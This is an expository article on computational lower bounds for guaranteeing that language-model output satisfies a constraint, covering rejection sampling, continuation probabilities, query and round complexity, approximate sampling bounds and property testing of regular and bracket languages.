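# Computational lower bounds on guaranteeing that generated text satisfies a constraint

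## What a guarantee on generated text means and how its cost is counted

A language model writes text in small units called tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. An autoregressive model writes one token at a time and draws each from a probability distribution that depends on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

p(x₁x₂…xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

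People often need the text to obey a rule. A program that reads a model's reply may accept only valid JSON, a data format in which one missing bracket makes the whole reply unreadable. A lyricist may want "a line of exactly twelve syllables", an example from *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026). The constraint set A contains the texts that satisfy the rule. In the lyricist's case, each token has a number of syllables, and A contains the texts whose numbers add up to twelve.

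The acceptance probability p is the chance that one unaltered draw from the model lies in A. It equals the sum of p(x) over all texts x in A, where p(…) with brackets means the model's probability of whatever is inside them. The acceptance probability depends on the model and the prompt as much as on the rule. Pachet and Roy observe that language models often come close to a metrical constraint and miss by one syllable, so a model can often nearly match the metre and still have a modest p.

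A guarantee is a promise that a procedure built around the model returns a valid text with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the failure probability the user will tolerate. The model alone returns a valid text with probability p, so it achieves δ = 1 − p. Achieving a smaller δ takes more computation, and a lower bound is a theorem that every procedure of a certain kind needs at least a certain amount. Such theorems are easy to misread because that amount depends heavily on exactly what the procedure has to return and what information about the model it can access.

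### Three tasks that sound alike

The weakest demand is the any-text task, which is to return any text in A. For JSON, a program can always print `{}`, which is valid, so it has δ = 0 and never calls the model. The lyricist could reuse the same twelve-syllable line every time. If A is the set of replies that contain no dangerous instructions, a fixed refusal is enough.

So a lower bound for the any-text task has to concern constraints for which nobody already has a valid text. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A computer can quickly check a proposed list by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a much faster way to find such a list than trying all the groups. Even here, the theorem has to cover a whole family of constraints, such as one for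 every possible friendship network, because for any single network that contains such a group, some program simply prints the answer, though nobody knows which program.

A stricter demand is that the text lie in A and that the model give it nonzero probability. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines constrained generation this way and requires the procedure to report failure if no such text exists. We call this the reachable-text task. The second condition is meant to rule out canned answers. In the paper's main example, the texts are strings of D bits and A contains those with an even number of ones, so the all-zeros string is a canned answer that always lies in A. The model generates the first D − 1 bits uniformly at random, then chooses the last bit to make the number of ones odd, unless the first D − 1 bits match a secret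 prefix, in which case it makes the number even. Only one string in A is therefore reachable, and the canned answer is wrong unless the secret prefix is all zeros.

The reachability condition matters less for the models people run. Most of them compute next-token probabilities with a softmax, which in exact arithmetic never outputs zero. Unless the sampling software cuts off the least likely tokens, every text is therefore reachable, and the reachable-text task is the same as the any-text task. A bound that relies on exact zeros needs a further argument before it applies to such a model, for instance by requiring a text whose probability is not extremely small.

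The most demanding version is the sampling task. The conditional distribution is the model's own distribution restricted to A and rescaled to sum to one:

p(x | A) = p(x) / p for x in A, and 0 for every other text

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) defines the target of constrained sampling as the model's distribution conditioned on the constraint, so that only valid texts come out and their relative frequencies are the ones the model would have given them. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) uses the same definition for texts that must fit a grammar. Few procedures sample from this distribution exactly, so the task allows an error, which most theorems measure in total variation distance. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) defines this distance as half the sum, over all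 outcomes, of the absolute difference between the probabilities under the two distributions. This equals the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. The sampling task is to return a text whose distribution is within total variation distance δ of the conditional distribution.

The sampling task uses the same δ as the other two tasks because the conditional distribution gives probability zero to invalid and unreachable texts, so a procedure within distance δ of it returns such a text with probability at most δ. Whenever p is above zero, a solution to the sampling task therefore also solves the any-text and reachable-text tasks, and a lower bound for the any-text task is also a lower bound for sampling. The converse is false. A program that always prints the same valid text x is at distance 1 − p(x | A) from the conditional distribution. If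 the model would write the empty pair of braces in one valid reply out of a thousand, a program that always prints it is at distance 0.999, close to the maximum of 1.

(Some theorems use KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities. Arnon and colleagues do, and they recall Pinsker's inequality, by which a small divergence forces a small total variation distance. For a distance of at most 0.01, a divergence of about 0.0003 bits is small enough.)

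Which task matters depends on the use. Botta and colleagues point out that someone who wants a proof or a working program needs only one good sample. Someone who wants JSON usually cares about its content too. The conditional distribution is one precise way to require that the constraint change the form of the reply but not the relative probabilities the model assigns to different content. This requirement is demanding, and many users would accept a weaker one.

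### The continuation probability

The sampling task can be solved exactly, and the method shows where the computation is needed. It uses the continuation probability V(prefix), which is the chance that the model, continuing from a given prefix, ends with a text in A. V equals p for the empty prefix, and for a finished text it is 1 if the text is in A and 0 otherwise. For any unfinished text, V(prefix) is the average of V(prefix + token) over the next token, weighted by the model's probabilities.

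Now suppose that the finished text will be valid, and ask how likely each next token is. By the definition of conditional probability, the answer is the chance that the token comes next *and* the text ends up valid, divided by the chance that the text ends up valid, with everything measured from the current prefix. The numerator is p(token | prefix) · V(prefix + token). The denominator is V(prefix). Hence

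p(token | prefix, A) = p(token | prefix) · V(prefix + token) / V(prefix)

Multiplying these probabilities along a whole text cancels each V in a numerator with the V in the next denominator, leaving the model's probability of the text times V(finished text) / V(empty prefix). This product equals p(x)/p for a valid text and 0 for an invalid one, which is exactly the conditional distribution. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), which calls V the survival probability, identifies the rule as a discrete version of Doob's h-transform, a standard tool for conditioning a random process on how it ends.

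A three-bit example from *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) is small enough to check by hand. The model tosses a fair coin for each bit, and a string is valid if it contains exactly one 1. Three of the eight strings qualify (001, 010 and 100), so p = 3/8, and the conditional distribution gives each of them 1/3. After a first bit of 0, the two remaining bits must contain exactly one 1, which happens half the time. After a first bit of 1 they must both be 0, which happens a quarter of the time. The rule gives the first bit the value 0 with probability (1/2 · 1/2) / (3/8) = 2/3. The remaining steps go the same way:

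| Prefix | V(prefix) | Exact chance that 0 comes next | Exact chance that 1 comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 3/8 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| 00 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

The strings 001 and 010 each have probability 2/3 · 1/2 · 1 = 1/3, and 100 has probability 1/3 · 1 · 1 = 1/3, as it should. Masking only removes tokens after which no valid text can follow, so it would leave the first bit at even odds and give the three strings probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. That distribution is at total variation distance 1/6 from the target.

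Given V, sampling would need only one model call at each position and one lookup of V for each candidate token. All the difficulty is in computing V, which is a sum over every possible ending, and the number of endings grows exponentially with the length of the text still to come. Some constraints avoid the sum. Pachet and Roy note that if A is the set of texts that begin with a given phrase, one can write the phrase down and let the model continue. "Exactly twelve syllables" has no such shortcut in general, because the probability of reaching exactly twelve depends on everything the model might still write.

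### What the procedure may see

A procedure limited to whole draws can send a prompt and receive a finished text, as a customer of a chat service does, but it gets no information about the texts it did not receive.

With next-token access, an algorithm can give the model any prefix, including one the model would almost never write. Theorems differ on what the algorithm gets back. The oracle of Botta and colleagues returns one sampled token per call. Pachet and Roy assume that the exact probability of every token is computable. This is a much stronger assumption, because a token with probability one in a million appears about once in a million calls, whereas a single evaluation gives its probability.

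Some models also provide conditionals in other orders, such as the distribution of the third word given the tenth. Masked diffusion models, for example, start from a row of blanks and need not fill them from left to right. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) derives exact conditioning for these models using the same kind of lookahead probability as V. The order affects how much computation is needed, although probability theory allows any order. Any distribution over texts factors into next-token conditionals, but Arnon and colleagues stress that this factorisation does not show how hard those conditionals are to sample.

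The most generous assumption is access to the full weights, which describe the model completely. Anyone who has them can eventually compute everything above, but the time required is an obstacle. For example, to get the distribution of the third word given the tenth from a left-to-right model, one has to sum over all the ways of filling the other positions before the tenth. This is the same problem as computing V for the constraint that the tenth word is the given one.

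Procedures also differ in their access to the constraint. An outcome verifier tests whether a finished text is in A. A process verifier evaluates an unfinished text, either by deciding whether it can still be completed to a text in A or by estimating V. A lower bound proved for procedures with more access also holds for those with less, but inferring the reverse is a common mistake.

### Counting the cost

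Many of the theorems count queries, which are calls to the model or to a checker. This is sensible when the model is large, since its calls then account for most of the computation. The unit matters because a call may produce one token or a whole text, and for a 500-token text the two counts differ by a factor of 500. Botta and colleagues define oracle complexity as the expected number of calls, whereas a guarantee needs a limit that holds with probability 1 − δ. The difference is small for the any-text and reachable-text tasks. If a procedure always ends in a valid text after T calls on average, it needs more than 2T calls at most half the time, so it can be stopped at 2T calls and restarted. The probability that ten such attempts all fail is below 0.001, and together they use at most 20T calls.

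The number of sequential rounds measures how long generation takes when model calls can run in parallel. A 500-token draft written left to right takes 500 rounds, because each token depends on the tokens before it. Writing a thousand such drafts in parallel takes 500,000 calls but still only 500 rounds. A user who has plenty of hardware and wants the text quickly cares mostly about rounds.

Running time counts all computation, including the work done between queries. Each query takes at least one step, so a lower bound on queries is also a lower bound on running time. But a problem can be computationally hard even when it requires no queries. Querying a model that tosses fair coins reveals nothing, because its distribution is already known, yet Botta and colleagues give easily checked constraints for which finding a valid output of such a model is NP-hard.

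### How firm a limit is

An information-theoretic lower bound is a minimum number of queries that holds whatever the computing power. In the secret-prefix example, the model's answers are the same whatever the secret is until a query happens to hit it, and no computation between queries changes that. The bound would therefore hold even if P = NP. It does not apply to a procedure that can read the model's weights, because such a procedure needs no queries and only its running time is left to bound. Botta and colleagues think the obstruction is plausible in practice, because language models often behave unpredictably on rare, long texts. That is a reasonable guess about real models, but the theorem concerns a model built to hide a secret.

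A conditional lower bound holds if some unproved assumption holds. Three notions from complexity theory supply most of the assumptions.

An algorithm is quick, or runs in polynomial time, if its number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a quick algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that no NP-hard problem has a quick algorithm.

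#P (read "sharp P") is the class of problems that ask how many solutions an NP problem has. Nobody knows whether polynomial time is enough for this counting, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

A one-way function is easy to compute, but given its value at a random input, no efficient algorithm can find an input that produces that value, except with negligible probability. Much of cryptography depends on such functions. Assuming they exist is stronger than assuming P ≠ NP, because it requires problems that are hard on typical inputs, not just on the worst ones.

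The continuation probability is a count in the #P sense, with each valid ending weighted by its probability. Pachet and Roy use this connection to show that computing the continuation probability exactly is #P-hard in general.

The P versus NP question was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote that he believes P ≠ NP and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported that most computer scientists also believe P ≠ NP, and that AI had not publicly broken any widely used modern encryption. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote on his blog that he was "virtually certain" the AI labs were holding back cryptographic results. Even if several ciphers were broken, other one-way functions could still exist. In November 2026 Anthropic used AI systems to prove VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic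 analogue of P ≠ NP. The theorem concerns only computations built from additions and multiplications, and it leaves open both P versus NP and how much computation counting requires.

One assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis, has already been refuted. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to n variables so that at least one of the three alternatives in every clause holds. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn), for some constant c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by Fortnow, recounts how OpenAI refuted this in October 2026 with an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives its own refutation, with an algorithm that also counts the solutions. Every lower bound that rested on the hypothesis has lost that support,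 although Fortnow adds that the bounds may still be true.

OpenAI's algorithm changes little for constrained text. Its running time is still far above polynomial, so results that assume only P ≠ NP stand. It also gives nothing new for Subset Sum, the kind of problem from which Botta and colleagues build their NP-hard constraint. The algorithm has no practical use either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from OpenAI's parameters that the version with the best bound is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits into a computer. Even a true hardness assumption may have little practical effect. Fortnow notes that P ≠ NP is compatible with solvers that work well on the instances people care about.

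Other limits apply only to a single method, and another method may avoid them. Botta and colleagues give a clear example in which the model tosses D fair coins and only the all-zeros string is valid. Generating whole strings and discarding the failures takes D · 2^D calls on average, or about 21 million for D = 20. Redrawing each bit until a perfect process verifier accepts it takes 2D calls on average, or 40. The 21 million calls result from discarding whole strings and don't measure how hard the valid string is to find.

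Pachet and Roy's theorem on the hardness of V applies to any procedure that samples by computing exact continuation probabilities. When p is not too small, a procedure can avoid computing V by drawing whole texts from the model and keeping the first valid one.

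## Generating whole texts and discarding the failures

Rejection sampling draws a whole text from the model and tests it with an outcome verifier. It returns the text if the text lies in A, and otherwise draws again from the same prompt. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) attributes the method to John von Neumann. Rejection sampling needs only finished texts and no knowledge of p.

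The output follows the conditional distribution exactly. The procedure returns a particular valid text x on its k-th draw if the first k − 1 draws all fail, which has probability (1 − p)^(k−1), and the next draw is x. Summing over k gives

P(return x) = p(x) · (1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …) = p(x) / p

because the series adds up to 1/p.

The method also works for other target distributions. Let q be the target distribution and let M be a number at least as large as the ratio q(x)/p(x) for every text x. The sampler accepts a drawn text x with probability q(x) / (M · p(x)), a step that *Rejection sampling from shape-constrained distributions in sublinear time* (2021) compares to flipping a biased coin. The sampler needs M draws on average to accept one text. For the conditional distribution, the ratio is 1/p on every valid text, where p is the probability that a drawn text is valid, and 0 on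 every other text. With M = 1/p, the sampler accepts every valid text and rejects every invalid one.

### The number of draws

The number of draws up to and including the first valid one has a geometric distribution with mean 1/p. A run of bad luck can last arbitrarily long, so a guarantee also needs a cap on the number of draws. The chance that n draws all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). Setting this equal to δ gives

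n = ln(1/δ) / p

If p = 0.001 and δ is one in a million, the formula gives about 13,800 draws, since ln(1,000,000) is about 13.8. Reducing δ raises the cap much less than reducing p by the same factor. Lowering the failure rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the cap, whereas a model that is ten times less likely to write a valid text needs ten times as many draws.

A procedure that draws one text at a time stops at the first valid one, so it rarely gets near the cap. With p = 0.001, it takes 1,000 draws on average. Making all 13,800 draws in parallel is faster, but the user then pays for all of them every time. Returning whichever valid text finishes first favours short texts, so the output no longer follows the conditional distribution. Numbering the draws in advance and returning the valid one with the lowest number avoids this bias.

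Small error rates per token compound, so p can be small for a long text. If each token of a 500-token text keeps the text valid with probability 0.99, given that everything before it was valid, then p = 0.99^500, or about 0.0066, and rejection sampling needs about 152 draws on average. At 1,000 tokens, it needs about 23,000. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) derives the same exponential growth for rejection sampling in many dimensions, with the number of dimensions in place of the number of tokens. The growth is much slower when the error rate is lower. With a probability of 0.999 per token, a 500-token text needs only about 1.65 draws on average.

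The cap depends on p, which users seldom know. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* reports a grammar problem in which 2 of 500 texts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct satisfied the grammar. This suggests p = 0.004, or an average of 250 draws per valid text, but two successes are too few for a precise estimate. A 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 0.0005 to 0.014, so the true average could be between 70 and 2,000 draws. A user who wants δ = one in a million and plans for the low end of the interval must allow about 28,000 draws. If none of the 500 texts had been valid, the data would have been compatible with p = 0, where no cap is enough. A fixed cap therefore gives a guarantee only for models and prompts whose p is known to exceed some positive value.

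### Why fewer draws cannot be enough

Rejection sampling looks wasteful, and one might hope that a cleverer rule for choosing among the draws would need fewer of them. It would not. Consider any procedure that makes independent draws X₁, X₂, … from the model, decides after each one whether to continue, and finally returns one of the texts it has drawn. Let T be the number of draws it makes. It can return a valid text only if one of its draws was valid, so

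1 − δ ≤ Σₖ P(T ≥ k and Xₖ is in A) = Σₖ P(T ≥ k) · p = p · E[T]

The first equality holds because the decision to make the k-th draw depends only on earlier draws, and the k-th draw is independent of those. The last step holds because the probabilities P(T ≥ k) sum to E[T]. Therefore E[T] ≥ (1 − δ)/p. When (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, rejection sampling capped at n draws achieves this bound exactly, so no procedure of this kind makes fewer draws on average.

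The cap on the number of draws is also optimal, because n independent draws contain no valid text with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability that a single draw is valid, and no selection rule can change this. With p = 0.001, keeping the failure probability at or below one in a million requires at least 13,809 draws.

Goc and Flamich (2024), in *On Channel Simulation with Causal Rejection Samplers*, use the same argument for arbitrary targets. They study data compression, where a sender and a receiver share a list of random draws and the sender transmits only the position of the chosen one. They prove that any sampler whose output follows the target q exactly needs, on average, at least as many draws as the largest value of q(x)/p(x). This bound holds even if the sampler can return an earlier draw instead of the latest one.

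The bound is information-theoretic and holds even for a procedure that fully knows the model's probabilities and the set A. It is weak because it assumes the procedure must return one of the draws, which rules out canned answers.

### Search without a clue

Suppose instead that the procedure may return any text but can learn about A only by testing finished texts. This is unstructured search over N candidates, K of which are valid. Testing one candidate gives no information about the others, except by removing one from the pool.

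Let the valid set be K of the N candidates, chosen at random. Until a test finds a valid candidate, every answer is "invalid", so the order of testing does not depend on which candidates are valid. The first T candidates in this order include T · K/N valid ones on average, and the probability that they include at least one is at most this average. Success with probability 1 − δ therefore takes at least (1 − δ) · N/K tests, counting the returned text as a test. The bound also holds when the order is randomised, because the argument applies to every order.

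If the model generates all N texts with equal probability, then p = K/N and the bound is again (1 − δ)/p. The order of magnitude is therefore still 1/p, even for a procedure that can return a text it did not sample from the model, provided that A is a black box and the model provides no information about which texts satisfy the constraint.

The factor ln(1/δ) is less robust because it can come from drawing the same invalid text repeatedly, which a systematic search avoids. With one valid text among 1,000, testing each text once is certain to find it within 1,000 tests, while independent draws need 13,809 tests to reduce the failure probability to one in a million. When there are many valid texts among vastly more candidates, repeats are rare and the factor remains.

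On a quantum computer, *Grover's algorithm* finds a valid item with a number of queries proportional to √(N/K), and *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World* notes that it works even when K is not known in advance. According to *Tight bounds on quantum searching*, any quantum procedure that finds a valid item with probability at least one half needs at least about 0.38 · √(N/K) queries in expectation. That is 12 queries for N/K = 1,000, but for N/K = 2^500, √(N/K) is 2^250, which is still far too many queries to run. Each query runs the checker on a superposition of many candidates, so the checker has to run as a quantum circuit, and a model and a checker on ordinary hardware cannot get this speed-up.

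### Coverage and approximate sampling

Exact sampling requires as many draws as the largest ratio q(x)/p(x), and a single text that is far more probable under the target q than under p can make that ratio enormous. If that text is still rare under q, leaving it out would do little harm. This raises the question of how much allowing a small error would reduce the number of draws.

The number of texts that must be generated depends on coverage, which measures how much more probable a text x is under the target distribution, q(x), than under the model, p(x). M is the largest value of the ratio q(x)/p(x), and C is its mean over texts drawn from the target. The KL divergence is the mean logarithm of the same ratio, also over texts drawn from the target. When the target is the model's distribution conditioned on the constraint, the ratio is the same for every valid text. M and C then both equal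 1/p, where p is the probability that the model generates a valid text, and the KL divergence is ln(1/p). When the target makes some texts more likely without ruling out the rest, as a stronger model's distribution might, the ratio varies between texts, so M and C differ and the KL divergence is no longer the logarithm of either.

Block and Polyanskiy ask how many independent draws a procedure needs if it must return one of them with an output distribution within total variation distance δ of the target. The selection rule may depend on the draws in any way.

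Their upper bound comes from a small change to rejection sampling. The modified method sets a cutoff, removes from the target every text whose ratio exceeds it, and runs ordinary rejection sampling on what remains. This takes about the cutoff times ln(1/δ) draws. Removing texts moves the target by a distance equal to the probability it gave them, so the cutoff has to be high enough to make that probability small. If the average ratio is C, Markov's inequality limits the probability to C divided by the cutoff, so a cutoff of C/δ keeps it to at most δ. A bound on the KL divergence is much less useful because it limits only the average logarithm of the ratio. Even a huge ratio has a modest logarithm, so the cutoff has to be exponential in KL/δ.

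| Known about the target | Draws that suffice, up to logarithmic factors and constants | Same formula for p = 0.01 and δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio M | M | 100 |
| Average ratio C | C/δ | 1,000 |
| KL divergence | exp(KL/δ) | 10^20 |

The last column applies all three formulas to one conditional distribution. A user who knows that the target is a conditional distribution needs about 100 draws, times a logarithmic factor. If the user knows only that the KL divergence is ln(100), or about 4.6, they have to allow for targets with the same divergence that need far more draws.

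The proof of the lower bound constructs such targets. It uses the fact that a procedure choosing among n draws has n chances to obtain a text from any given set, so it returns one with at most n times the model's own probability. Wherever q(x) is larger than n · p(x), the procedure returns x with probability less than q(x), and the total variation distance is at least the sum of these shortfalls. For the conditional distribution, this sum is 1 − np as long as n is below 1/p. Even a distance of one half, which is a very poor approximation, therefore requires at least 1/(2p) draws, half the lower bound for an exact match.

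Suppose the target gives probability 0.2 to a certain kind of text, which the model writes with probability 1/740, and the two distributions have the same relative probabilities within that kind of text and outside it. The KL divergence is only about 0.8. But 74 draws produce this kind of text with probability at most 74/740 = 0.1, so the output is at distance at least 0.1 from the target. If the model writes such text even more rarely, many more draws are needed, while the KL divergence grows only logarithmically.

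Block and Polyanskiy call their bounds essentially tight, which is true of their form but not of their values. Both bounds grow exponentially in KL/δ, but the constant multiplying KL/δ is one half in the lower bound's exponent and four in the upper bound's. With a KL divergence of 1 and δ = 0.1, the explicit lower bound is 74 draws and the explicit upper bound is more than 10^18. They also prove that for some target with finite KL divergence, the error after n draws shrinks only slightly faster than 1/ln(n), so halving the error means roughly squaring the number of draws. A small KL divergence is therefore weak evidence that a few draws will be enough.

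Some targets cannot be approximated closely with any number of draws. If the target gives probability 0.1 to texts that the model cannot generate, the distance never falls below 0.1. The conditional distribution does not have this problem when p is above zero, because it gives no probability to such texts.

### Changing the prompt between draws

All these bounds assume that every draw comes from the same prompt. A procedure can also put earlier attempts into the prompt, which changes the distribution of the next draw and may raise p. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (Yu, Di and colleagues, 2025) analyses how much this can help. Its reward function scores each finished answer between −1 and 1, and the aim is an answer that scores close to the maximum.

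The analysis assumes that the training data comes from a finite set of writers and that each document contains several answers by one writer. A model that has perfectly learned this data uses the answers in its prompt to infer which writer it is probably imitating, and continues accordingly. If the prompt contains no answers, the model's chance of answering correctly is an average over all the writers.

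Suppose a writer who accounts for 1% of the data gives the correct answer with probability 0.1, and the others never do. Then p = 0.001 with a bare prompt, and independent draws need 1,000 attempts on average. If the prompt already contains enough text typical of the good writer, the model imitates that writer and needs only 10 on average. No set of earlier answers in the prompt can raise the chance of success per draw above 0.1, because an average over writers is never higher than the best of them. Yu and colleagues therefore get a lower bound of about 1/b draws for adaptive procedures, where b is the best writer's chance of a correct answer.

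Their method, reward-filtered sequential best-of-n, tries to approach this limit. It draws from the bare prompt until it has collected a certain number of answers with scores above a threshold, and then keeps those answers in the prompt for further draws. Let B be the number of draws that the collection takes on average. Up to logarithmic factors, the total number of draws is

- 1/p, if 1/p ≤ B
- 1/b + √(B · (1/p − 1/b)), if 1/p > B

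In the example, with B = 40, the second formula gives about 209 draws instead of 1,000. On easy prompts, where 1/p is at most B, the method has no advantage over independent draws. On hard prompts, it reduces the number of draws to about its square root at best, and this saving depends on B being small.

This last condition matters a great deal for constraints because a yes-or-no outcome verifier gives no partial credit. The first answer that passes the filter is already a valid text, which ends the search. Collecting even one example takes 1/p draws, and the formula for easy prompts applies. Sequential filtering can find a first valid text sooner only if some answers fall short of the goal but still indicate which writer to imitate. The theorem makes this assumption explicit by requiring every answer above the threshold to be more probable, by a fixed factor, under the best writer than under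 any other. If the assumption fails, the method can reinforce its own mistakes. The output also does not follow the conditional distribution, because the procedure deliberately changes the distribution it draws from.

In experiments on five mathematics and science benchmarks with two small Qwen3 models, Yu and colleagues found that reward filtering was consistently more accurate than independent draws for the same number of attempts. On three of the benchmarks, the other methods gradually caught up as the budget grew. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, keeping every earlier answer in the prompt without filtering was slightly worse than independent draws on the easier problems, though much better on the hardest ones. The scores in these experiments came from a learned model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that with an imperfect scorer, picking the best-scoring of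 more draws can make the result worse.

### How large p is in practice

Rejection sampling often takes little compute. In *Cross-Dialect Generalization Without Retraining*, Rath (2026) used SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, to write programs in MLIR, a family of languages that compilers use internally. Token masking enforced the grammar. Rejection sampling enforced a rule that masking did not cover, that a program may use a value only after defining it and only with the right type. With a budget of five retries, the sampler averaged 1.83 attempts per program.

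This figure is not quite an estimate of 1/p, because the budget cut off the longest runs and the first attempt took the model's most likely permitted token at every step instead of sampling at random. The guarantee covers only the rule that the sampler tests. In one run over the test's 200 prompts, 52% of the programs passed the compiler's verifier, which checks much more than the order and types of values. Rejecting programs that failed this verifier would have lowered p and required more draws.

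*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) measured plain rejection sampling on several tasks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct needed an average of 2.06 draws to produce a database query that followed the grammar of SQL. Obtaining 100 different valid molecules of a prescribed chemical class took 793 draws, or about 8 each. On a task that asked for XML files with certain declarations, 2,000 draws produced fewer than 100 valid files, so each valid file took more than 20 draws on average.

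Averages like these can hide a few very hard prompts. If 99 prompts have p = 1 and one has p = 0.001, a draw on a random prompt is valid 99% of the time, but the expected number of draws averages about 11 per prompt, and the hard prompt accounts for 1,000 of the 1,099 total. With a cap of five draws, the method would still succeed on about 99% of prompts overall but would almost always fail on the hard one. A guarantee for every prompt therefore depends on the smallest p rather than the average success rate.

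### When 1/p stops being a limit

A procedure that draws whole texts from one fixed prompt and must return one of them needs on the order of 1/p draws. The bound has the same order for a procedure that may return any text, if it can get information about A only by testing finished texts and the model's probabilities do not favour valid texts. Access to prefixes removes these restrictions. A procedure that can query the model on unfinished texts can assemble a text that the model would almost never generate in a single draw, and a process verifier provides information about A before the text is complete.

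In the 500-token example, rejection sampling generates about 152 texts, or 76,000 tokens. Checking each token with a process verifier as it arrives, and redrawing only those that fail, takes about 505 token draws. The result follows the conditional distribution exactly in this example because all valid prefixes of the same length are equally likely to lead to a valid text. Most constraints lack this property, so redrawing tokens distorts the distribution. Prefixes can still help without this distortion. On the XML task, Parys and colleagues ruled out prefixes that cannot lead to a valid text and obtained 100 exactly distributed valid files from 440 draws.

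The proof of the 1/p bound does not hold for procedures with prefix access, but such access does not always reduce the number of queries needed. In the secret-prefix model of Botta and colleagues, a procedure may query any prefix, but without a process verifier the expected number of queries is still exponential in the length of the text.

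## Checking a text: partial reads and fallible checkers

The bounds on rejection sampling count draws from the model, but not the computation needed to check each draw. They also assume an outcome verifier that never errs. These simplifications matter little for a format like JSON, but a constraint like truthfulness has no exact verifier, and a verifier's errors can undo the guarantee.

### How much of a text a checker must read

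Suppose first that an exact rule for validity exists. Many such rules are regular languages, which are sets of texts that can be recognised by a finite automaton, a machine that reads a text once from left to right and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. *A Quantum Query Complexity Trichotomy for Regular Languages* (Aaronson, Grier and Schaeffer, 2018) proves that an ordinary computer deciding exactly whether a text belongs to a regular language must read either a constant number of characters or a number proportional to the text's length. For example, checking whether a text starts with a brace requires reading only one character. Checking whether a string of bits has an even number of ones requires reading the whole string, because changing any bit changes the answer.

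Property testing relaxes the task so that a checker can read less. A text of n characters is ε-far from the constraint set A if at least εn of its characters must change to make it valid. A tester reads some positions and must accept each valid text and reject each ε-far text, in both cases with probability at least 2/3. Either answer is acceptable for an invalid text that is not ε-far. A one-sided tester never rejects a valid text.

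Alon, Krivelevich and colleagues, in *Regular Languages are Testable with a Constant Number of Queries*, proved that every regular language has a one-sided tester whose number of reads doesn't grow with the length of the text. The number of reads is about 1/ε, times logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the automaton. The proof uses infeasible stretches, which are pieces that no valid text of the same length could contain at that position. One cuts the text from left to right into the shortest infeasible stretches. Changing the last character of a stretch makes it feasible again, and a bounded number of further changes joins it to its neighbour. A text with few infeasible stretches is therefore close to valid, so a text far from valid must contain on the order of εn of them. Most of these must be short because they all fit into n characters, so a modest number of randomly placed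 windows will probably cover one.

The number of reads has to depend on ε. Let the only valid text be a string of n ones, and divide the positions into 1/ε equal blocks. A text with zeros in any one block and ones everywhere else is ε-far from valid. A tester that reads from fewer than a third of the blocks misses the block of zeros too often, so a reliable tester needs at least 1/(3ε) reads.

*The Trichotomy of Regular Property Testing* (Bathie and Fijalkow, 2025) showed that, for long texts, testing a regular language takes either zero reads, on the order of 1/ε, or on the order of log(1/ε)/ε, with nothing in between. The even-ones language takes zero reads because every text is at most one change away from it, so no long text is ε-far and a tester can accept every long text unread. The string of ones takes on the order of 1/ε. One language that needs the highest rate repeats the parity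 rule many times, by requiring an even number of b's between each c and the next d. A tester can detect a violation only by reading the whole stretch between the two markers. The violations may sit in many short stretches or in fewer long ones, and a tester that fixes its positions in advance has to make enough reads to cover every scale, which adds the logarithmic factor.

The classification covers only one-sided, non-adaptive testers. A non-adaptive tester chooses all its positions before reading any. The conference version of the paper lacked the restriction to non-adaptive testers. The corrected version shows that this restriction is necessary, because an adaptive tester can test a repeated-parity language of this kind with only about 1/ε reads. The rates for adaptive testers in general are still unknown.

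JSON allows nesting to any depth, so no finite automaton can recognize it. It belongs to the context-free languages, the sets of texts that a recursive grammar can describe. For these languages, the number of reads a tester needs can grow with n. Balanced brackets are the standard example, though with only one type of bracket the number doesn't grow if the tester may sometimes reject a valid text. *Query Complexity of Testing Structured Parenthesis Languages* (Jackman, Palit and Raskhodnikova, 2026) shows that about 1/ε² reads are then both enough and necessary. The paper's tester samples positions and estimates whether the running count of open brackets dips below zero or ends above it. Alon and colleagues had already shown that a one-sided tester for this language, which never rejects a valid text, must read a number of characters proportional to n.

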